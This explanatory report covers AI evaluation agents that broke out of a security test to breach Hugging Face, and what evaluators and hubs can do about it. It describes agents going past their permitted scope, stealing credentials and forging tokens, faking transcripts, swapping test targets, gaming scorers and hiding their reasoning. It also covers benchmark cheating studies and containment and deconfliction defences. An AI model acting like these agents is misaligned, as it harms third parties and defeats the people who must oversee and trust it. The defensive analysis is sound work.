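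Before a test can start, Anthropic's rules require outside partners to verify that the sandbox has no unintended connection, and to have the model under test try to escape while people supervise it closely. Anthropic recommends doing this inside a second sandbox with no internet access. The company stopped all its security tests on 23 July and had resumed both internal and external ones by 31 August. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

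The delays are easier to justify for tests that switch off a model's safeguards and give it hours to attack a target. A short test in which the model only answers questions and cannot run code needs much less protection.

### How much instructions can help

Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that security controls alone may not be enough as agents become more capable. Evaluators can also make the agents less likely to attack the environment.

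Anthropic now recommends that every prompt list the permitted targets and actions and state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model may conclude from it that the real systems it finds are simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

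OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its assigned target during ExploitGym. It used this to compare the simple prompts it gives research models with the system prompt and harness of Codex, its commercial coding agent. The Codex set-up includes instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With this set-up, these attempts could fall to less than 1% of their original level.

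OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and "could" leaves room for smaller reductions in other conditions. Its report also gives a similar figure, a more than 100-fold reduction, for the ChatGPT harness and prompt. Both figures are relative, so some attacks could remain in a large evaluation. If 5% of 20,000 runs would otherwise attack outside systems, a reduction to 1% of that level leaves 10 runs. Even a few could matter, because in July one agent's discoveries were available to hundreds of others.

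The result also reflects the prompt and the harness together, so it does not show which made the difference. Evaluators who adopt the production set-up would need to check whether it also lowers scores on the permitted task. If it does, they could use it for most tests and reserve the simpler set-up for measuring maximum ability under the strictest isolation.

Newer models may behave better without special instructions, but not reliably. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting how they would behave on real systems.

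## Protecting benchmark answers, test targets and scorers

Hugging Face stored material about the benchmarks used in OpenAI's test, although it had no part in the test itself. Benchmark makers publish tasks on the hub and keep some solutions there in private or gated repositories. Researchers also share trajectories, which are step-by-step records of earlier runs. The trajectory of a successful run contains a solution, even if the official answers are stored elsewhere. An agent that is stuck on a task therefore has a reason to search the hub.

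OpenAI reports that on 13 May, one of its agents in a training run searched Hugging Face's website for a missing file because it reasoned that its exercise might have come from there. On 26 May, agents asked for access to two gated benchmark datasets. On 9 July, the agent that had started the main message board found a gated dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym and asked the other agents for credentials. According to Wijk and colleagues, this request started the search that found the exposed user tokens.

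### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI reported that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Hugging Face took the same view. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution or trajectories from a private dataset. The model also chose one main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or trajectories for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they think some agents wanted trajectories for reasons other than finding a solution.

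The order of events supports their conclusion. According to Wijk and colleagues' summary, agents had found within four hours a way to calculate the correct flag for any task, so an answer key would have added little. But the agents had read about the judge in the ExploitGym paper and expected it to reject a calculated flag. OpenAI was apparently not using the judge, so the agents would have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

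The two accounts overlap, since nearly all the agents in the sample were looking for information about the scorer and most were also looking for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because better protection for the solutions on Hugging Face would have removed only part of the agents' reason to attack it.

### Keeping answers away from the model

Benchmark makers have four common ways to protect answers.

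| Method | What it prevents or reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gated access | Prevents casual downloads and automatic collection | Anyone with an approved account, or its token, can read the file |
| Encryption | Prevents search engines and training datasets from picking up readable answers | It fails if the model can also get the key |
| Canary string | Reveals that someone copied the file | It does not block access |
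| Server-side scoring | Prevents the evaluator and the model from seeing the answers | Repeated attempts can reveal them, and the server has to process untrusted submissions |

Gating depends on the dataset's owner recognising an unsuitable request. On 10 July, agents applied for access to private datasets, and owners approved a few of the requests. One agent chose a particular stolen token because its account looked established and seemed more likely to win approval. Gating also depends on the hub's security. After the agents obtained a production credential, one used it to read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset without approval.

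Encryption protects benchmark answers better if only the scorer holds the key. Some benchmark makers publish the key beside the encrypted file, because they only want to keep the answers out of search results and training data. Publishing the key this way does little to stop an agent that can run code, since the agent can follow the same decryption instructions as a human researcher.

A canary string is a unique piece of text that the benchmark maker puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, the benchmark was probably in its training data. An evaluator can also search test logs for the string to see whether an agent opened the answers. These checks miss copies of the benchmark that leave out the string.

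With server-side scoring, the benchmark maker keeps the answers on its own server, receives each submission and returns a result. This gives the best protection of the four, but the maker has to run the server for as long as people use the benchmark. It also has to limit the number of attempts, because repeated feedback on whether guesses were right can eventually reveal some answers.

None of these methods helps if the benchmark maker accidentally includes the answers in the test. Many coding benchmarks give the model a real software project with a known bug, and the project's version history may contain the later fix. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, reports that all four agent benchmarks used to test them exposed solutions to some degree, through version history or web searches. The models' developers removed the history from the test images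 and offered this change to the benchmarks' maintainers.

Copying answers can raise a benchmark score substantially. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench from the version history. Its reported score was 81.4%, but without those answers it would have been about 61%.

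Marking copied answers wrong may be too harsh, because the model might have found them without the leak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An improved check flagged 11 questions that a group of cooperating agents had answered in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents got 8 right, and their overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.24.

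For a single agent, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Evaluators should say which correction they used, because a rerun gives the model a second chance at only the flagged questions and can bias the score in the model's favour.

### Checking that the target is genuine

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents also tried to make their tasks easier by building altered versions of many ExploitGym targets. An attacker could break into these versions through the intended flaw even if that was impossible in the original. The agents then needed the test platform to start an altered version in place of the real target.

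The false CyberGym image in OpenAI's package mirror was one attempt to replace a test target. The image was meant to be fetched when a target restarted. Some agents crashed their own targets to force a restart, although this almost certainly meant failing the task.

Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed, and OpenAI found no evidence that any run had used the false image. If a run had used it, a pass on that task would have shown only that the agent could break into a target other agents had weakened.

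The substitution was possible because the name of an image does not determine its contents. People usually request a container image by its tag, a readable label that can point to one image today and another tomorrow. An evaluator can avoid this by pinning the digest:

1. The evaluator records the digest of each target image when it first checks the benchmark.
2. The test configuration requests the image by this digest and not by its tag.
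3. The platform calculates the digest of the image it receives.
4. If the two digests differ, the platform refuses to start the target and alerts staff.

The false CyberGym image would have failed at the last step, whatever name the mirror had given it. The list of digests has to be kept where the agents cannot edit it, and the evaluator has to get the first digest from a trustworthy copy. An evaluator that recorded the digest from the mirror after the substitution would have pinned the false image.

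Pinning also prevents some accidental errors. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in a benchmark of command-line work. Some of the 28 had stopped working properly because they relied on outside software that had changed since the benchmark was built. Pinning an image freezes only the software inside it, so a target that downloads more software when it starts can still change.

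### Scorers that the model cannot predict or alter

The agents could calculate ExploitGym's flags because the test generated them from task details and a default secret value using a fixed rule. The remedy is to generate a random flag for each run, place it in the target and keep the scorer's copy outside the agent's reach. Agents then cannot calculate the flag from public information, and a flag that one agent posts on a message board will not work for the others.

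A correct flag does not show how the agent got it, even if the flag was randomly generated. To check, the scorer can rerun the submitted exploit on two fresh copies of the target, one with the flaw and one with the developers' fix. Each copy has a new flag. A genuine solution should obtain the flag from the flawed copy and fail on the fixed one. A memorised flag fails on both, while an exploit that uses a different flaw will probably succeed on both. Some exploits work only part of the time, so the scorer may have to repeat the test.

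The scorer also has to be separate from anything the agent has controlled. In July, part of the scoring ran in the agents' own containers. Some agents left behind programs that would post to the message board when the scorer ran, and one of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

Popular benchmarks have the same weakness. SWE-bench adds a model's proposed fix to a project and then runs the project's tests in the same container. Wang, Li and colleagues found that a submission could include a nine-line file that marked almost every test as passed, and that the scorer would accept those results. A safer scorer copies only the permitted changes into a clean container, treats everything they produce as untrusted, and decides the result outside the container.

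Logs need similar protection, but stopping agents from editing them is not enough. Agents falsified parts of some July transcripts by taking control of the software that carried commands and results between the model and its container. They may have fed false information into the logs that OpenAI's graders see, even if they could not edit those logs.

An evaluator therefore needs a second record from outside the agent's container, such as the target's log or the network traffic between the two machines. If a transcript shows an exploit running but the target received no connection at that time, the transcript is wrong.

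### Finding scoring artefacts

A defect in a test can produce a false pass or a false failure. Evaluators can check for false passes before testing real models by running a null agent, which does nothing or submits an empty answer and should score zero. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 audit, found that an agent could pass tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench by doing nothing. This can happen when the right outcome is to leave a customer's record unchanged, because the scorer passes both a correct refusal and no work at all.

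A null agent finds only the simplest defects. Deliberately unsolvable tasks expose more, because a model can pass them only by taking a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking tasks from two coding benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. To make sure the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, they discarded any that the original solution or an empty submission could pass.

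GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. These figures measure how readily a model takes shortcuts when they are available, not what share of its passes on ordinary tasks is false.

Zhong and colleagues also tested several remedies. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest scores. Making the tests read-only preserved honest scores but stopped only the models that cheated by editing the tests. When models could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

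Security benchmarks can use the same idea by including some targets in which the developers have already fixed the flaw. ExploitGym contains impossible tasks by accident. Wijk and colleagues report that its designers estimate 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, but only 198 were never solved in OpenAI's tests. Either the estimate is too high, or about 70 to 160 tasks have at least one pass that came from something other than the intended flaw.

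Held-out variants help to detect leaked or memorised answers. The benchmark maker writes new tasks of the same kind, keeps them private and compares the scores. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 public tasks and 60 of 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063

The gap of 0.20 is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 25 tasks in each set, the standard error would be 0.126 and the same gap would be much weaker evidence. The gap might also exist because the private tasks are harder. Testing several models helps rule this out, because harder tasks should lower all their scores, whereas a leak may have helped only some of them.

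### Reviewing the runs that passed

Some false passes can be found only by reading the record of what the model did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an AI monitor that searches the records of the institute's security tests for actions that break the rules or fall outside the task. Every model AISI examined had attempted to cheat. Attempts occurred in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, the highest, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

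These are rates of attempts, and the monitor may have missed some. AISI staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of their knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated any published result.

Asking the model is a poor substitute for this work. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cases. These gaps are another reason to be cautious about the motives that Wijk and colleagues found in the July transcripts, some of which came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

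AI monitors also miss some cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, they caught 86–89% of it on short programming problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor catches half of the false passes and finds 10, it has probably missed about 10 more. Evaluators can estimate the catch rate by testing the monitor on known false passes.

Reviewers also need a clear rule for what counts as an exploit attempt. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose. The agent's reasoning can support a finding, but reviewers do not require it, because models reveal very different amounts. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each finding. *OWE-Bench* leaves out 11 borderline cases but publishes them so that others can apply a stricter rule.

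People who submit results can also cheat. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes one entry whose harness contained encrypted solutions and another that included the benchmark's test files. An evaluator who checks only the model's actions could miss this, because the answers were in the harness before the test began.

### How common the defects are

Outside audits have found serious defects in most of the benchmarks they examined. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, reports that a 2025 audit applied a 43-item checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven. WebArena, one of the ten, relied partly on an AI judge that could get simple addition wrong.

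Audits in 2026 went further and built working demonstrations. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April a team at the University of California, Berkeley, got full marks on six of eight benchmarks without solving a single task. The team scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

In May, Wang, Li and colleagues, also at Berkeley, published BenchJack, a tool that directs an AI coding agent to find and demonstrate such defects. It found 219 in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. One of the nine was OSWorld, where the score had been 73% a month earlier. The increase suggests that a low audit score can reflect a weak attack and does not prove that a benchmark is sound.

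The audits show that models could cheat without being detected, but not whether any have. Published scores on a benchmark may be genuine even if BenchJack gets a near-perfect score on it, but the scores alone cannot confirm this, so someone has to review the runs.

Repairs worked well only where the basic design was sound. After one round of fixes, BenchJack's original attacks mostly failed, but a second run of the tool found new ones. With these included, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks. The others tended to have structural faults that small code changes could not correct, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

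Two more rounds brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10% for the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero for WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack both guided and tested the repairs, so zero means this tool found no further attack. A different auditor, or a more capable model under test, might still find one.

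## Telling a test run from an attack and tracing its source

Reviewing transcripts can correct a false score after a run, but staff watching a live system have to decide within minutes whether to step in. In July, Hugging Face's defenders saw signs of a break-in but did not know that a test was causing it. OpenAI's staff had known since June that a test was causing alarms, and they let it continue.

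### Warnings that nobody connected at Hugging Face

Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous early server-side request forgery attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up. Companies usually collect records of such attempts in a SIEM, software that gathers security logs from many systems, and often mark blocked attempts as needing no response. This makes sense for a single blocked request, because public services receive many. But repeated attempts against the same service suggest that someone is looking for a way in, and the agents eventually found one that the block did not cover.

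Several tools, including the SIEM and software that monitors running programs, also produced signals once the agents were inside. According to noze's summary of its timeline, Hugging Face did not correlate these signals or raise their priority as it should have. On its own, a new pod with full access to its host might be a maintenance job, and a new machine on the private network might belong to an employee. On the evening of 11 July, both appeared within 90 minutes, and between them someone read a store of 136 production keys.

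The agents sent commands through more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that captures web requests, and through public sites for sharing text and files. This made the traffic harder to spot, because an alarm based on a site's reputation would not have flagged these services.

Hugging Face credits its own AI with eventually detecting the compromise. A language model sorts the company's security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and correlating several signals revealed the compromise. This is compatible with noze's account if the correlation came late. The agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 46 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access.

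Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This shortens the delay after a system has recognised a serious event, but it does not help if the system rates each event as low priority and never combines them. The rules for correlating events therefore matter at least as much as weekend staffing.

### OpenAI found the source but let the test continue

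OpenAI had warnings before the alarm of 27 June. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI. On-call staff traced the June alarm to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue.

On 5 July, after the overloaded mirror had failed, another alert led responders to an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They also found unauthorised repositories, added programs that could run commands, and changes to the mirror's settings. The agents had first gained administrator rights at 20:15 UTC on 26 June, almost nine days before responders opened a security incident. Quieter agents might have gone unnoticed for longer, since the outage led responders to look.

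OpenAI preserved the mirror's storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt mirror running in about five and a half hours. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

The responders had repaired the known flaw, but OpenAI then restarted agents that were likely to look for another. On-call staff had identified the message board in June, but incident response leaders did not understand at the time how important the agents' messages were. Like Hugging Face, OpenAI had the relevant information but had not put it together.

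The test caused the June scan of the research network, but the scan went beyond the test's limits. Knowing the source should have made it easier to act, because OpenAI could switch off its own run, while Hugging Face had to fight an intruder it did not control.

OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 on 19 July and began the first shutdowns 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a host machine. At 17:34, an agent captured the flag for its assigned task, so a check that looked only at the result would have recorded a success.

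OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

Outside reviewers have not tested most of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June, the compromise found on 5 July and the response on 19 July.

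### How the companies linked their investigations

On 20 July, the public still did not know who was behind the attack or which model had carried it out, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. Hugging Face's notice had described the intrusion in general terms, with no network addresses, account names or file digests that another company could compare with its own logs.

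OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face as a customer, on 16 July according to Willison and on 17 July according to OpenAI's report. Responders found the link later, while investigating the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. They examined a file that agents had stored with an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and identified the account that held it. The account also contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had found the same account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package mirror.

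The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence if they had come from a public source, because two unrelated intruders could have found them there. At that stage, OpenAI concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The storage account match had a similar weakness, because the agents had found the account's login details in a public archive of leaked text. The hostname match is harder to explain by coincidence, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use OpenAI's internal mirror. Together, the three matches made a common source very likely.

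The discovery owed a lot to chance. According to OpenAI's report, the attack on its own infrastructure was not one of the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. If that attack had not set off an alarm, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the credentials. Even so, a week passed between the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face and the exchange that identified them.

### Deconfliction in authorised tests

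In security testing, deconfliction is the procedure defenders use to check whether suspicious activity belongs to an authorised test. They need it because organisations often hire testers to attack live systems without telling most of the security staff, to find out whether the staff notice.

TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing financial firms, gives the task of telling a test from an attack to a small control team inside the firm. Its members know about the test and can halt it, while the defenders are not told. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* recommends written rules of engagement that set out what the testers may attack, how to distinguish their machines from others, whom to call in an incident and when to stop.

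Suppose a bank has hired testers to attack its payroll system. At 14:05, a defender sees someone guessing passwords on a payments server and reports it to the contact for the test. The contact finds the source address belongs to the testers, but according to their log, they were working on payroll at that time. Either the testers have gone beyond the payroll system, their log is wrong, or someone else is using their machine. The contact stops the test, and the defenders treat the password guessing as an attack until they know more.

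An address match alone would have led to the wrong decision, as the match with an ExploitGym run did at OpenAI. The contact also has to compare the activity with the agreed scope and the testers' log. Real attackers can strike during a test, so defenders cannot assume that all unusual activity is part of it.

The bank in this example consented to the test, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any test by OpenAI. Through deconfliction, the laboratory and the hub could have identified the source sooner and stopped the run, but the intrusion would still have been unauthorised.

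### A version for AI evaluations

Laboratories and hubs could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. Before a run, the laboratory records a run identifier, the permitted targets, the start and end times, and the person on duty.
2. A gateway outside the sandbox adds the identifier and a digital signature to every request that leaves the laboratory's network. The signature covers the destination, the time and the content of the request.
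3. A hub that receives a suspicious request checks the signature against the laboratory's public key, which it finds in a shared directory.
4. The hub calls the number in the directory. The person who answers can look up the run and has the authority to stop it.

The directory would have to include contractors and public bodies as well as AI companies. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (Cimpanu, 2026) covers an incident involving the AI Security Institute. The people its agents targeted would not have found the institute in a list limited to commercial laboratories.

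The table shows how a hub could use the result of the signature check.

| What the hub finds | What it may mean | What the hub does |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature, and the hub has agreed to a test | An authorised run | Compares the activity with the agreed scope |
| A valid signature, but no agreement | A run that has left its limits, or a misused gateway | Blocks the activity and asks the laboratory to stop the run |
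| An invalid or expired signature | A copied marker or a technical fault | Blocks the activity and informs the laboratory |
| No signature | Any source, including an escaped test | Judges the activity by what it does |

Much of the July traffic would have fallen into the last row. The agents worked from a machine at Modal and used other people's accounts, so a gateway at OpenAI could not have signed their requests to Hugging Face. Signatures work only when traffic comes directly from the laboratory, so a request without one may still have started in a test.

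The directory would probably have helped more. OpenAI's hostname appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, and with a directory the responders could have looked it up and called someone able to search OpenAI's logs. OpenAI's report does not give the date on which Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, so the directory could have saved anything from a few hours to several days.

### Copied markers and models that notice them

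Attackers could copy a plain label such as "evaluation run" to make their activity look like a test. A signature tied to one destination, time and request is much harder to reuse, but an intruder who controls the gateway or steals its key can produce valid signatures. Agents stole the mirror's signing key in July, so a laboratory would have to keep the gateway and its key outside the research environment.

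The hub can also remove most of the incentive to copy a marker by treating marked requests as strictly as unmarked ones. An attacker with a false marker would then gain nothing and would prompt a call to the laboratory. The remaining danger is that busy staff treat marked requests more leniently anyway, especially if most turn out to be harmless. Hubs could test for this by sending their own staff marked requests that break the rules.

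Models may also detect the marker. The gateway adds it after the request has left the sandbox, but an agent could still read it by contacting a website that displays the requests it receives. A model that detects it is being tested may behave more cautiously, which would make the result less useful, or it may take more risks. Anthropic's models had justified attacks on real systems by reasoning that the systems were part of a simulation, and a marker containing the word "test" could support that conclusion. A random number that only the laboratory can interpret would reveal less and also keep the name of an unreleased model private.

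A marker also grants no permission, so a laboratory could not defend an intrusion by pointing out that it had signed every request.

### Contain first, attribute second

These checks take time, and an agent can do a lot of damage before they finish. Responders therefore need a rule for acting while the source is still unknown. If p is the probability that the activity is unauthorised, H the harm that pausing it would prevent, and C the cost of pausing legitimate work, a pause is worthwhile when:

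p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose pausing a legitimate run costs $10,000 and leaving a real intrusion alone for another hour costs $1 million. Staff should pause the run if the probability of an intrusion is above about 1%. If the intrusion could cause only $40,000 of harm, the threshold rises to 20%. These amounts are invented, but they show why responders should not wait until they are sure when an agent may have reached production credentials.

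The source matters less to this decision than it may seem. Tracing activity to a test makes it less likely to be unauthorised only if the activity is within the test's limits. The possible harm depends on what the agent can reach, whoever started it. A practical rule would be:

1. Check whether the activity has reached, or tried to reach, anything outside its permission. If it has, or if staff cannot tell, contain it.
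2. Use narrow and reversible measures where possible, such as pausing one run, isolating one worker or suspending one token, and preserve the evidence.
3. Verify any marker and call the listed contact. Do not use contact details supplied with the suspicious request.
4. Resume the activity only if the evaluator confirms that it belongs to the test and the target's owner confirms that it was permitted.
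5. Otherwise, handle it as an intrusion and continue tracing the source.

Under this rule, OpenAI would have paused the ExploitGym run on 27 June at the first step. At Hugging Face, repeated blocked requests would have justified suspending the accounts behind them and looking more closely at the workers. That might not have kept the agents out, since they had several accounts, but it would have brought a person into the investigation earlier.

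OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. OpenAI also aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the activity could continue for up to an hour after detection. At Hugging Face, the agents took 30 minutes to go from controlling machines in the cluster to holding 136 production keys. For events this serious, an automatic block is safer than a deadline for a human decision.

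Staff could explain the alarm of 27 June, but it was still correct, because agents were scanning the network. If responders count an explained alarm as a false positive, the new rule would permit the same mistake. OpenAI is developing severity levels that cover attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between runs and attempts to defeat another company's security controls. If these levels applied regardless of the source, such an alarm would be harder to dismiss.

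Containing an incident before knowing whether it is a test or an attack has drawbacks. A hub that suspends accounts on weak evidence will lock out legitimate users, and an attacker could deliberately set off alarms to interrupt a rival's work. Narrow measures limit both problems. For example, isolating one dataset worker delays some previews, while shutting down the whole service would affect every user.

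### Who is legally responsible

Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main law against hacking. He compared the incident with the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. Its author, the graduate student Robert Morris, was convicted. An appeals court held in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to damage them.

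The lack of authorisation would be easy to prove in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI acknowledged it in its own report, but intent would be harder. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI set its agents to attack targets inside its own test environment. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or knew of the intrusion while it was happening. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to prove that a person or the company had the necessary intent.

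A commenter on Schneier's post thought the conduct looked more like recklessness and saw a gap in the law. The act covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional, so carelessness in running a test would probably not be enough for a conviction. Schneier also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. That is a fair point about political reactions, but a prosecutor would have the same difficulty proving intent.

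California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. This civil claim depends on what OpenAI could have expected and what precautions it should have taken, not on whether anyone wanted the break-in.

OpenAI's August report, published before California sued, described the agents' actions as unintended and attributed them to a rare combination of events. Lowenstein's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a law firm's note to clients, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had called the incident unprecedented. OpenAI can also point out that it repaired the first known flaw in the mirror before restarting its tests, and that the agents then exploited a previously unknown one.

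The earlier warnings weaken this position. An attack on this scale may have been new, but by 7 July OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, exchange messages and take over the mirror. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its leaders' ignorance of the message board may not help the company much in court, because US law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer.

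## Auditing a hub after a compromise

Whatever a court decides about OpenAI, people who download models from a hub need to know much sooner whether an intruder has altered them. An audit works towards that answer in six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Rebuild the timeline.
3. List every credential the intruder touched.
4. Establish what the intruder read.
5. Establish what the intruder changed.
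6. Notify the people affected.

In practice the steps overlap, because a company cannot wait for a finished timeline before disabling stolen passwords. The order still matters, since a mistake in the timeline carries over into the list of credentials. If that list omits a credential, the audit can miss everything the intruder did with it.

### Preserving evidence and rebuilding the timeline

Wiping compromised machines destroys evidence, so responders who want to wipe them quickly should first copy the disks, memory and logs to storage that the intruder cannot reach. They should also record a digest of each copy so that they can later show nobody has changed it. Evidence on other people's machines, such as the agents' log on the machine at Modal, is harder to secure.

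A copy of a system's records is weaker evidence if it was made after intruders could have altered them. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent managed to delete a message. They think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they could not rule it out.

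The interactive replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* sorts 17,613 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. The clusters average fewer than three actions each, so grouping still left far too many entries for staff to review by hand during an emergency.

Hugging Face also separated real effects from decoy activity. Its notice does not explain how, but the company had both the agents' log and its own platform logs to compare. An investigator with both can read them together as follows.

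| Agents' log | Hub's log | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shows an action | Shows its effect | The action succeeded |
| Shows an action | Shows no effect | The action failed, was a decoy, or fell in a gap in the hub's log |
| Shows nothing | Shows an effect | The agents' log is incomplete, or someone else was responsible |

The second row needs the most care, because an investigator who assumes that every unconfirmed action was a decoy will miss real damage wherever the hub kept no log.

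The agents also made their traffic hard to read by compressing stolen data, splitting it up and scrambling it with a key. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets that investigators found in the same logs once they could reverse the scrambling. If Hugging Face had relied on the first search, any working secrets it missed would have remained usable. Even the later search may be incomplete, since the summary that Schneier reproduces says investigators deciphered "most" of the agents' encrypted material.

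### Listing the credentials

For each credential, the list should record what it could open, when the intruder could first read it, whether the intruder used it, and when staff revoked it. Logs often do not show whether an intruder copied a password from a file. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* therefore argues that a credential "only needs to be readable" to count as compromised. Delinea sells credential-management software, but the rule is sensible because replacing a password unnecessarily does much less harm than overlooking a stolen one.

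Blocked requests are a poor guide to the damage. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still read the store of 136 keys.

The tokens that the agents forged cannot appear on a list of stolen credentials, because Hugging Face never issued them. If the hub logs both when it issues tokens and when services accept them, investigators can look for accepted tokens that have no record of being issued.

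Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Advising everyone also protects users whose tokens the investigators failed to find.

### What the agents read

Database audit logs and network flow records helped Hugging Face narrow its estimate of what the agents had read. An audit log lists the operations each account performed on a database. Flow records list which machines exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the content.

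Flow records are useful for ruling out large thefts, but not small ones. Suppose a database holds 500 GB and the compromised machines sent out only 2 GB during the whole intrusion. The intruder almost certainly did not copy the entire database, but 2 GB is enough for millions of short customer records. Hugging Face's finding that nobody extracted its internal database in bulk likewise does not rule out a smaller theft. Dubach also points out that logs showing no bulk extraction do not prove that no data left the network.

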